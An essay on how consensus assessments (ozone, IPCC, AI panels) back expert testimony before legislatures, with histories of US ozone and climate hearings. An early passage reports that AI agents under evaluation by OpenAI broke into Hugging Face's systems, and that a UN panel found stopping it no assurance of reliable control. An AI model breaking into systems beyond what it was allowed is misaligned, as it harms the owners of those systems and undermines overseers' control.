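# Consensus assessment reports as backing for expert testimony: ozone, climate and AI

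## What a consensus assessment is and how a witness uses one

A consensus assessment is a report in which a commissioned group of experts jointly judges what the existing research on a question shows, without doing new research. Governments and UN agencies have sponsored assessments of the ozone layer since the 1980s, of climate change since 1990 and, more recently, of artificial intelligence. Scientists who testify before legislatures often base their statements on these reports. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, use "assessment" a little more broadly, for any formal effort to assemble knowledge in public for decision makers, which may include new research. They exclude private expert advice. That exclusion matters for testimony because an opponent can check a public report and quote it back.

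A witness can give a personal opinion ("I believe") or report a panel's conclusion ("the assessment finds"). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN press release from September of that year, contains both kinds of statement, and a witness could use either at a hearing. It announced the 40-expert panel's assessment of an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, commented under his own name that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". The panel's collective conclusion, introduced with "The Panel finds", is that stopping this one incident is no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under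 control.

Listeners will trust Bengio's comment as much as they trust Bengio, and an opponent can offset it with one other eminent computer scientist who disagrees. An opponent can also challenge the panel's finding, but that takes more work, because they have to argue that 40 people from every region misread the evidence or that someone chose them badly.

This backing is limited to what the panel agreed on. In the same brief, the panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, and also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A witness who goes on to predict a catastrophe is again stating a personal belief, and a committee may not notice where the testimony changed.

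### How witnesses reach a hearing

At a hearing, a legislative committee takes statements from witnesses and questions them. US congressional committees hold hearings to collect information and opinions on legislation, oversee executive agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government officials, and about one in twelve came from universities or think tanks.

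Nobody has a right to testify at a hearing. Staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair usually sends the invitations. A committee sometimes tries to cover all reasonable points of view and sometimes invites only witnesses who hold particular ones (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015). House rules entitle the minority party to its own witnesses on at least one day. Members rarely invoke the rule because the majority normally agrees to invite the minority's choices (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2025). The joint committee that first proposed the rule, in the 1960s, described testimony from witnesses "representing both sides of the issue" as normal procedure.

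That custom is fair to the parties, but it hides how opinion divides among experts. If nineteen in twenty specialists agree on a point and each party brings one scientist, the committee sees an even split. Larger panels help only a little, because a few witnesses picked by politicians are not a representative sample of a field. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, opens with the example of an early hearing on the coronavirus, for which a Senate committee called four witnesses.

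A legislator who hears two scientists contradict each other can compare their credentials, employers and manner, but somebody has to read the papers to judge the dispute on its merits. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced some 750 reports under a politically balanced board of legislators. Ban and colleagues found that after Congress abolished the OTA, the two House committees that had used it most drew a smaller share of their witnesses from universities and think tanks, rather than a larger one to make up for the loss. The share fell by at least 24% relative to its earlier level, measured against the trend in other committees. The researchers suspect that a simultaneous cut in committee staff contributed, since staff find and prepare technical witnesses. Two committees are a small sample for an estimate, but a decline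 makes sense because committees need some expertise to know which experts to call.

Congress has some scientists of its own. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing on improving the scientific and technical advice Congress gets, a speaker pointed out that the House science committee employs expert staff. The same year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, set up a science team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team provided more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress interviewed for Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, considers the team better than nothing but not a one-for-one replacement. The article reports that company briefings fill much of the remaining gap on AI.

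Legislators may also not want to learn from a witness. *Scientists in Congress*, a study by Ban, Park and You of transcripts from 1997 to 2018, found that members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, particularly on polarised issues. Committees invite relatively more researchers to hearings that have no bill attached, when the chair has not yet taken a position. An assessment presumably has its best chance of informing legislators at that stage.

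### Four bodies that write assessments

The ozone assessments are the oldest of the four series. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme sponsor them for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. US agencies and the European Commission are also sponsors. Hundreds of scientists write and review each edition, and a new one appears every four years. The executive summary of the latest, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already public, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose laboratory hosts the assessment online.)

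The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was established in 1988. Scientists and policy experts draft its reports, which its member governments commission and accept. Each cycle takes five to seven years and produces at least three main reports and a synthesis. In the last cycle, two of the main reports ran past 2,000 pages and a third past 3,000, so most readers know the IPCC through its summaries for policymakers, whose wording governments approve line by line. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the studies cited in the IPCC's first assessment equalled about 60% of the indexed climate literature, and that the figure had fallen to around 15% by the sixth. Some of the drop may reflect stricter standards of quality. Even so, a witness who cites the IPCC now relies far more on its authors' selection of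 studies than a witness in 1990 did.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the International AI Safety Report. The report, chaired by Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) thirteen months later. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, with guidance from over 100 experts, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers make no policy recommendations.

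The UN AI panel, or Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is the newest. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society and government, and serve three-year terms. The panel must report every year to the Assembly's new forum on AI governance. It issued its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before the forum met in Geneva, and plans the next for May 2027. Between annual reports it writes shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, such as the Hugging Face incident.

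### From mandate to release

All four bodies follow roughly the same steps. A sponsor sets the mandate, somebody chooses the authors, the authors write a draft, outsiders review it, a smaller group writes a summary, and the sponsor or the panel releases the result. NOAA's timeline for the 2026 ozone assessment gives dates for each step.

In 2024, organisers circulated a discussion paper so that scientists could comment on what the report should cover, and picked lead authors. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025 and had rough drafts ready by April and fuller drafts in July. The steering committee read the fuller drafts first, and external reviewers had them from mid-September to mid-October. After meetings to work through the comments, the authors delivered second drafts at the end of January 2026, and the steering committee and then external reviewers reviewed the chapters again.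 A panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to review the executive summary. The summary went to the treaty's secretariat in September, and the full assessment follows on 31 December.

The full report could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026, so it will be seven months behind the literature when it appears. Such a delay matters little for the ozone layer, which changes over decades, but it could matter a great deal for AI. The UN panel instead published its September brief within months of the incident, as an "advance unedited version". A witness who relies on the brief has more recent evidence than an ozone scientist would, but the text is less polished.

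### Why many experts might count for more than one

An assessment is likely to carry more weight when it comes from a committee than from a single scientist, because a committee may be more accurate and because users may trust its report more.

The argument from accuracy is statistical. Suppose $n$ experts each estimate some quantity, such as the warming that a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Each estimate misses the truth by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The average of the $n$ estimates then has an error with variance

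$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because high guesses cancel low ones. If $\rho$ is above zero, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many experts join. With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.3, forty experts are about as accurate as three independent ones, and a hundred are hardly better than forty. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging does not reduce it at all.

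Experts in one field can make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, run related models and often trained in the same departments. The number of names on a report is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, and a legislator would learn more by asking how many separate lines of evidence led to the finding. Agreement between reports can also be less independent than it looks. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI panel, and both groups draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

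Still, assessment authors argue over their guesses rather than just averaging them. A specialist can catch a mistake that an average would have kept, though a forceful colleague can also persuade the group to accept a new one. Discussion makes errors more alike even where it makes them smaller, which is one reason to send drafts to reviewers who did not take part.

A report helps a witness only if the committee trusts it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise credibility, salience and legitimacy together. The theory came out of a long research programme on environmental assessments. Clark and colleagues explain that users find an assessment credible when they trust its data, methods and inferences, salient when it bears on a decision they face, and legitimate when they think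 the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Because users make these judgements, the same report can have all three qualities in one country and lack them in another. A case study in Clark and colleagues' volume examines why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries.

The three can also conflict. A panel that admits only the most-cited specialists may gain credibility with scientists but lose legitimacy with countries that have few such specialists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN AI panel faces this problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

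The evidence supports the theory moderately well. Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to explore propositions rather than to test them, and they concluded only that reaching some threshold on all three qualities appeared necessary but not sufficient for influence. Testing the theory also risks circularity, because if a researcher infers that a ministry found a report credible from the fact that the ministry used it, no case could count against the theory. A fair test needs evidence of how users regarded the report that does not depend on what they later did with it.

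### What would show that a report added weight

The weight of testimony is its influence on what a committee, agency or court accepts as established. Nobody can observe that influence directly, but four signs of it are worth looking for in hearing records, committee reports, regulations and judgments.

The most visible sign of an assessment's influence is a citation in the committee's report or in a bill, but members can add a citation to a decision they had already made. It means more when opponents argue from the assessment. An industry witness who quotes the low end of an IPCC range wants a different policy from the opposing scientist, but has accepted the IPCC's authority to set the range.

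A committee may also keep treating a finding as settled in later documents after a scientist with good credentials disputes it at a hearing. This takes years to observe, but it is probably the closest to what a witness hopes to gain, since one opposing expert could offset a witness who said "I believe".

Finally, agencies and courts may rely on the assessment. They must give written reasons, which a losing party can challenge on appeal, so a weak source is riskier for them than for a committee.

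Even all four signs together would not prove that the report made the difference, because the science may have become stronger or the politics easier. Clark and colleagues asked their case-study authors to separate such changes from the effect of the assessment. The most informative comparison would be between testimony given to the same legislature on the same subject before and after the first international assessment of that subject.

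## The ozone case: testimony before and after the international assessments

Congress heard testimony on the ozone layer before any large international assessment existed, just after the first one appeared, and in 1995, when critics of the science held the majority in the House. Ozone is therefore a good subject for a before-and-after comparison, although many other things also changed in those twenty years.

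The ozone layer is a thin concentration of ozone in the stratosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so inert that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

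### Rival witnesses and moving estimates

When House and Senate committees considered the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974 and 1975, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Rowland, Molina and other academic chemists told members what their calculations implied, and the manufacturers' witnesses replied that the theory was unproven. Raymond McCarthy of DuPont, the largest producer, promised a House subcommittee that the company would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The industry also paid for an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist who ridiculed the theory. Members of Congress who were not chemists had little besides their impressions of the speakers to help them judge who was right.

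US officials waited for a National Academy of Sciences committee to review the evidence. In September 1976 the committee supported the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and within weeks federal agencies announced that they would end the use of CFCs in most spray cans. They did so in 1978. A purely national assessment therefore had considerable influence on US policy.

It carried much less weight in Europe, where several governments had their own CFC producers to consider. Britain's Department of the Environment published reviews in 1976 and 1979 that put more stress on how unreliable the models were. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson 2003), the fullest history of the negotiations, describes a period with many assessments but none that all sides accepted, so a government could cite the one that suited it.

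The academy's own estimates also changed from one report to the next. Each report estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed constant at close to their 1970s rate.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | about 16.5% (range 5–28%) |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

New laboratory measurements caused most of these swings. In 1977 researchers found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds runs much faster than chemists had assumed. The faster reaction leaves more of the molecules that release chlorine from its inactive forms, so the predicted ozone loss roughly doubled. New measurements of other reactions then lowered the estimate again. The academy's committees were right to revise their numbers each time, but the revisions meant that a company that had argued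 for delay in 1979 could tell Congress five years later that about four-fifths of the problem had gone away.

No observation could settle the matter quickly, because the estimates were for a distant future. If the atmosphere holds an amount $B$ of a CFC, emissions add $E$ each year, and the gas has an average lifetime of $\tau$ years, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{\tau}.$$

If emissions are constant, the amount levels off at $E\tau$. It reaches about 63% of that level after one lifetime, which is around 50 years for one of the two main CFCs and 100 for the other. If emissions grow by a fraction $g$ each year, the amount never levels off, because in the long run it is $E/(g + 1/\tau)$, which rises with $E$. The academy's constant-emission figures were therefore reassuring only to readers who expected the market for refrigerators and foam to stop growing.

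Governments began negotiating a treaty in 1982 and signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs.

### Watson's assessment

Robert Watson, a British-born chemist who managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, set out to replace the competing reports with a single report that everybody would contribute to. NASA and the World Meteorological Organization led the work, and two other US agencies, the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry joined as sponsors. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* filled three volumes and came out in 1986, so some people date it to that year.

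Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, summarised the findings in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled between 1975 and 1985. If emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, the models predicted an average loss of about 9% of the world's ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century, with larger losses at some latitudes and in some seasons.

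Nine per cent is much lower than the academy's 1979 figure, which had not led to any treaty limits, so the size of the estimate can hardly explain the new report's influence. The authorship had changed. A European delegate who wanted to dismiss the estimate now had to dismiss scientists from the delegate's own country, and the European Commission had helped to pay for their work.

The industry's reaction is the best evidence that the 1986 assessment had an effect. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, announced that it would support international limits on the growth of CFC production. Kevin Fay, who spoke for the Alliance's successor, testified about this change to Congress in 1995. The American Institute of Physics report on the hearing, *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), records his admission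 that in 1980 the industry had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory. He said that taking part in the 1986 assessment led industry representatives to conclude that continued growth in CFCs might bring "serious and unacceptable future environmental risks". Fay was speaking nine years later, when the companies had invested in substitutes and had a reason to say that science had changed their position. Still, an industry lobbyist had little to gain from telling a sympathetic committee that the industry had been wrong.

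### The Senate hearings of 1986 and 1987

Senator John Chafee, a Republican from Rhode Island, held two days of hearings on ozone and climate in June 1986. He opened by rejecting the comparison with Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling, and said the scientific evidence pointed to a serious problem. Watson presented the new assessment and added that he personally believed global warming was inevitable, with only its size and timing in doubt. The press coverage focused more on this personal belief than on the panel's finding.

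In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey had reported that ozone over their station was falling drastically every spring, a loss that no model had predicted. There were several possible explanations, including changes in the winds, and the assessment could do little more than note the observation. When Watson returned to the Senate in 1987, he told people that the cause of the ozone hole was not yet known, rather than using it as proof of the danger from CFCs. The negotiators followed this advice and set the hole aside. Benedick reports that they worked from the models of global loss.

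This caution deprived the case for controls of its most frightening evidence, but it also meant that the rest of the testimony would not have been discredited if the hole had turned out to have a meteorological cause. In October 1987, after research aircraft had flown through the hole and found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was lowest, witnesses could present senators with a much firmer link between chlorine and the ozone loss.

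By then the Senate had already voted 80 to 2, in June 1987, for a resolution urging President Reagan to seek strong controls. Some members of the administration wanted to weaken the American position at the time, and newspapers had just reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative to controls. On 16 September governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

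Watson's testimony does not by itself explain the 80 votes. Senators had also heard from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose economic analysis put the benefits of controls far above the costs. American industry, which was already under a ban on most spray-can uses, wanted its foreign competitors to face limits too. Compared with the hearings of the 1970s, though, members argued less about whether the theory was sound and more about how deep the cuts should be and whether other countries would make them, a difference that matters for the weight of testimony.

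### The Ozone Trends Panel and the duty to assess

The treaty rested on predictions, and poor data made it hard to tell whether people had already thinned the ozone layer outside Antarctica. One satellite instrument had recorded a large decline, but its sensor had degraded in orbit, and ground stations had changed their calibration. In 1986 NASA and other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with more than 100 scientists from ten countries, to re-examine the records. The panel reanalysed the raw measurements station by station, so it did new research as well as judging old results.

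Watson and colleagues announced the panel's conclusions on 15 March 1988. The panel found that, after allowing for natural cycles, ozone over the northern middle latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live, had fallen by 1.7–3.0% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. It also judged that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole.

DuPont's decisions that month are the closest thing in the story to a controlled test. Three senators had written to remind the company of its old promise to stop production if the evidence became credible. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. Neither the available substitutes nor the number of competitors can have changed much in those twenty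 days. DuPont also had a scientist of its own on the panel, so managers could ask a colleague whether the finding was sound.

The Senate approved the treaty on 14 March, by 83 votes to none, the day before the panel reported. The panel therefore cannot have secured ratification, although people sometimes tell the story as if it had.

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol made this kind of report mandatory. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties must assess their control measures using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. A government can dispute the findings, but it has agreed in advance that the panels will report and that the parties will discuss the report.

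The arrangement soon affected the schedule of cuts. The panels reported in 1989, and in London in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In its next report, in late 1991, the scientific panel found ozone losses over middle latitudes in spring and summer as well, when more people are outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the deadline forward to the end of 1995.

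### The hearing of September 1995

After Republicans won the House in November 1994, Dana Rohrabacher of California became chair of the House subcommittee on energy and environment. In February 1995 he announced plans to investigate charges that people had put political pressure on scientists, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *O.C. House Leaders Target ‘Phony Science’* (1995). The subcommittee took ozone as its first case study and held the hearing on 20 September, a little over three months before the CFC deadline. The full title of the printed record, the House Committee on Science's *Scientific integrity and public trust* (1996), includes the phrase "stratospheric ozone, myths and realities".

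Two bills were under consideration. John Doolittle of California wanted to postpone the ban to 2000. He told the subcommittee that "there has not been a sufficient showing of scientific evidence" for the earlier date, the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported. The bill from Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, went further. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, describes it as a repeal of the EPA's authority to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

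Rohrabacher intended to "hear from both sides equally". Fred Singer, a physicist who ran the Science and Environmental Policy Project, testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion and that the international community ignored contrary evidence. Sallie Baliunas, an astrophysicist affiliated with the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, said that people had discouraged her from working in areas that might contradict the accepted theory. Rohrabacher called this the most serious thing to come out of the hearing.

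Watson, by then at the White House science office and a co-chair of the international assessment, answered Singer by describing how the reports were produced. He said hundreds of scientists from developed and developing countries had prepared and reviewed them, including some who had started out as sceptics. The Soviet Union and the chemical industry had both doubted the theory until their own scientists joined the work. AIP notes that Fay, whose alliance had 250 member companies, backed him up. Watson's reply effectively countered the charge of suppressed dissent because he could name former opponents, one of whom was also a witness at the hearing.

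Watson's position was weaker on the timing of the American decision. Rohrabacher, DeLay and Doolittle blamed the accelerated phase-out on NASA's announcement in February 1992 that an ozone hole might form over the Northern Hemisphere. Watson replied that the announcement contained no error and that a media event was unlikely to sway scientists around the world. His reply is persuasive about the Copenhagen agreement, which followed the panel's 1991 report. But President George H. W. Bush had sped up the US phase-out within about a week of the announcement, and no northern hole formed that winter. The critics were right that a frightening press conference had hurried the US decision, though by then the assessment supported it.

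*Junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003), a post on an Australian economist's blog, reports that Representatives Doolittle and DeLay both conceded that they were not aware of the WMO–UNEP reports. DeLay said that he had formed his view from reading people like Singer. When a Democrat pressed Doolittle for peer-reviewed support, he declined to get into what he called "mumbo-jumbo". It also emerged that Baliunas had never published a refereed paper on stratospheric ozone, and that Singer's substantial contributions dated from about twenty years earlier.

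An assessment is of limited use to a witness whose listeners give peer review no weight. Watson's testimony largely described the assessment process, which the members he most needed to convince saw as the problem. AIP reported that the chair, Rohrabacher, declared himself "more skeptical now than before the hearing" at the end of a separate session in the series that year, on global warming, where Watson again defended peer review.

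Other members reacted differently. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, said that policymakers had to "go with the best available science at the time". John Olver, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that waiting for certainty might leave Congress with irreversible damage.

The Democrats replied formally a year later, when George Brown, the senior Democrat on the full committee, published a staff study called *Environmental Science Under Siege*. It examined the charges made at the ozone hearing and at two others, on climate and dioxin. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996), the staff found no credible evidence of misconduct by scientists or officials. They accused the majority of assuming that truth was more likely to be found at the fringes of science than in the mainstream, and that Congress could decide scientific questions by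 acting as a court. They also objected to the majority's definition of "sound" science as empirical proof, which would exclude computer models and so prevent action against harms that had not yet happened.

Brown's study was a partisan document, released two weeks before an election. One of the witnesses it called fringe scientists complained about this in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He had testified about dioxin, and he defended his testimony by saying that it quoted or paraphrased a review by the EPA's Science Advisory Board, which Congress had established. He too, then, relied on a committee's backing. The dioxin dispute was about which official review to believe, whereas Singer and Baliunas had no comparable body to cite on ozone.

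Neither bill became law, and American production of CFCs ended on schedule at the close of 1995, apart from a few exempted uses. This outcome has simpler explanations than the assessments. President Clinton would very probably have vetoed a repeal, delay would have put the United States in breach of a treaty, and companies that had spent heavily on substitutes did not want the old products back. Three weeks after the hearing, Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the theory in dispute, which probably also hurt the sponsors' case. The assessments had little effect in the hearing itself, but they had contributed to several of these obstacles years earlier, through the treaty's schedule and the industry's change of mind.

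### Would it have happened anyway?

Many people who hold up ozone as a model for other problems are told that it was an easy case, because a dramatic hole appeared in the ozone layer, substitutes were available, and only a handful of companies made CFCs. In the mid-1980s DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply.

The small number of producers surely made an agreement easier to reach and enforce. But the number was just as small in 1980, when there was no progress toward one, so it cannot explain why governments acted in 1987. With many producers, though, the assessment might have been useless.

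Substitutes are a harder case, because their availability changed over time, partly in response to the policy. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. In 1987 most users, apart from makers of spray cans, still had no replacement to buy. Parson gives much of the credit for the later, faster cuts to the treaty's technology panel, on which engineers from the user industries worked out how to do without CFCs sooner than expected. If that is right, an assessment helped produce the easy conditions that supposedly made assessments unnecessary.

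The ozone hole is the most serious rival to the 1985 assessment as an explanation for the politics of 1986 and 1987. It became public a year before the assessment did, and no method can fully separate their effects. Benedick insists that the negotiators did not take the hole into account, and the treaty's text supports him, since the agreed cuts were far too small to close it. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that people could set the hole aside so neatly. She argues that it made precaution seem reasonable while its cause was still in dispute, and that the science alone did not require any particular policy.

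Litfin also draws attention to the EPA staff who translated the science by reframing the question as one of chlorine. They asked how far emissions had to fall to stop chlorine from building up, rather than how much ozone a given policy would save, which depended on disputed models. By the equation above, emissions must drop to $B/\tau$, the amount that the atmosphere removes each year, and in the mid-1980s that meant a cut of about 85%. This was much easier to explain to a politician than a stratospheric model. The reframing was also the work of a few officials with a purpose, rather than the conclusion of 150 scientists.

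Peter Haas reached a related conclusion in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and a wish to act on it, and whose positions let them influence the American government and UNEP. On this view, the report mattered less than the access to policymakers that the scientists who wrote it had. Watson, for example, organised the assessment, briefed the administration and testified to the Senate, and another chemist presenting the same three volumes might have achieved less.

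These accounts are compatible with the assessment having had a real but limited effect. It ended the argument over whose national report to believe, which had held up the negotiations, and it persuaded an industry that had been waiting for a refutation. The ozone hole made the problem urgent, and officials set a target. DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is the one episode in which a panel's finding seems to have changed a major decision within days. DuPont had publicly promised to abide by the evidence, which legislators rarely do.

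### The 2026 assessment

The series that grew out of Watson's project has reached its eleventh edition. The 2026 assessment has a 55-page executive summary and four co-chairs, who come from universities in Britain and Rwanda and from two US agencies. The subjects listed by NOAA have spread well beyond CFCs. They include the chemicals that replaced CFCs, the links between ozone and climate, and the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by adding reflecting particles to the stratosphere.

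People will compare this edition with the previous one, from 2022. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates depend on countries keeping to current policies.

Emissions are now disputed more than the chemistry of the stratosphere. Manufacturers may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Governments exempted this use because they assumed that only about 0.5% of the material would leak. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment had already found larger emissions than expected. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann,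 Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences. According to the magazine article *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026), feedstocks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. If the delay is that long, a witness who relies on the recovery dates in the 2022 assessment will be too optimistic.

The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 also shows why it helps to have a trend that many experts have examined. It was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and an opponent of the treaty could easily present it as proof of failure. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses the cold air over Antarctica. The agency's scientists say that the hole would have been even larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, and that the ozone layer remains on course to recover later this century.

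Officials can still cite larger figures than the assessments do. Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022 estimated that the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, spoke of avoiding up to one degree. Seki's figure included the effect of more efficient cooling equipment, so the two are consistent, but a legislator who heard only the larger number would overestimate the panel's finding for the amendment alone.

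The same meeting took up a dispute that countries would once have argued through rival national reports. Countries report much lower emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than atmospheric measurements imply. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's scientific and technology panels presented an update on the gap. The parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further analysis, but they failed to agree on a decision about new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

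## The climate case: from one scientist's testimony to the IPCC in hearings and courts

James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had no international assessment to cite when he gave the most famous climate testimony in the United States. He spoke to the Senate energy committee on 23 June 1988, during a heat wave and a severe drought. The IPCC first met that November and has since answered Hansen's main question six times, so it is possible to compare one confident scientist with a cautious panel on the same point.

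### Hansen's 99%

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, gave the senators three conclusions. The Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He could link the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". In his computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already making hot summers more common. Washington had hot summers in one year out of three between 1950 and 1980, and the simulations projected them in 55–70% of years during the 1990s.

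Hansen's well-known 99% figure referred only to his confidence that the warming was a real trend. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C relative to the 1950–1980 average, roughly three times the normal scatter of annual temperatures, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1%. He gave no such figure for the cause, but argued that climate models predicted a warming of about the right size and that parts of the expected pattern were visible, such as a cooling stratosphere above a warming surface. He conceded that this pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge".

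The Associated Press (1988) opened its report that day with Hansen's statement that nobody could blame the current drought on the greenhouse effect. Later retellings were less careful. Craig (2008) wrote in Columbia University's alumni magazine that Hansen was "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the Earth and causing droughts and heat waves, but Hansen had not attached that number to either claim.

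Even the narrow claim is easy to misread. Let $W$ be a warming as large as the one observed, $N$ the hypothesis that only natural variation is at work, and $G$ the hypothesis that greenhouse warming is at work too. Hansen's 1% is $P(W\mid N)$, the chance of such a warming if nature alone is responsible. A senator wants to know $P(N\mid W)$, the chance that nature alone is responsible given the warming:

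$$P(N\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid N)\,P(N)}{P(W\mid N)\,P(N)+P(W\mid G)\,P(G)}.$$

Suppose the senator starts out undecided and thinks a warming this large had an even chance of appearing if the greenhouse theory is right. With Hansen's 1% for $P(W\mid N)$, the probability of a purely natural cause is about 2%. But if slow natural swings are larger than the scatter of a few decades suggests, $P(W\mid N)$ might be 10%, which would raise the probability of a purely natural cause to about 17%.

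Many of Hansen's colleagues objected on roughly these grounds. Richard Kerr described their reaction in the journal Science in June 1989, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Tim Barnett, a climate researcher at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, thought temperatures varied far too much from decade to decade for anyone to say the greenhouse signal had appeared. Yet Kerr found that the missing qualifiers troubled most of the critics more than Hansen's conclusion did. One participant at a workshop that spring guessed that in a secret ballot most of those present would say greenhouse warming was probably under way. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022), a post on a climate history blog, calls Kerr's piece a good article with a bad title, which seems fair, since the experts largely shared Hansen's suspicion but would not have stated it without qualifiers.

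Speaking alone also left Hansen open to interference from his employer, the federal government. When he returned to the Senate in May 1989, the White House budget office had changed his written testimony to make the conclusions sound less certain, and Senator Al Gore revealed the change at the hearing. Hansen (1989), in *Climate Surprises*, told the senators that he was giving his team's scientific conclusions and "not necessarily NASA policy". A government can negotiate the wording of an IPCC summary before it is approved, but its budget office cannot change the text afterwards for one witness.

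### Six answers to the same question

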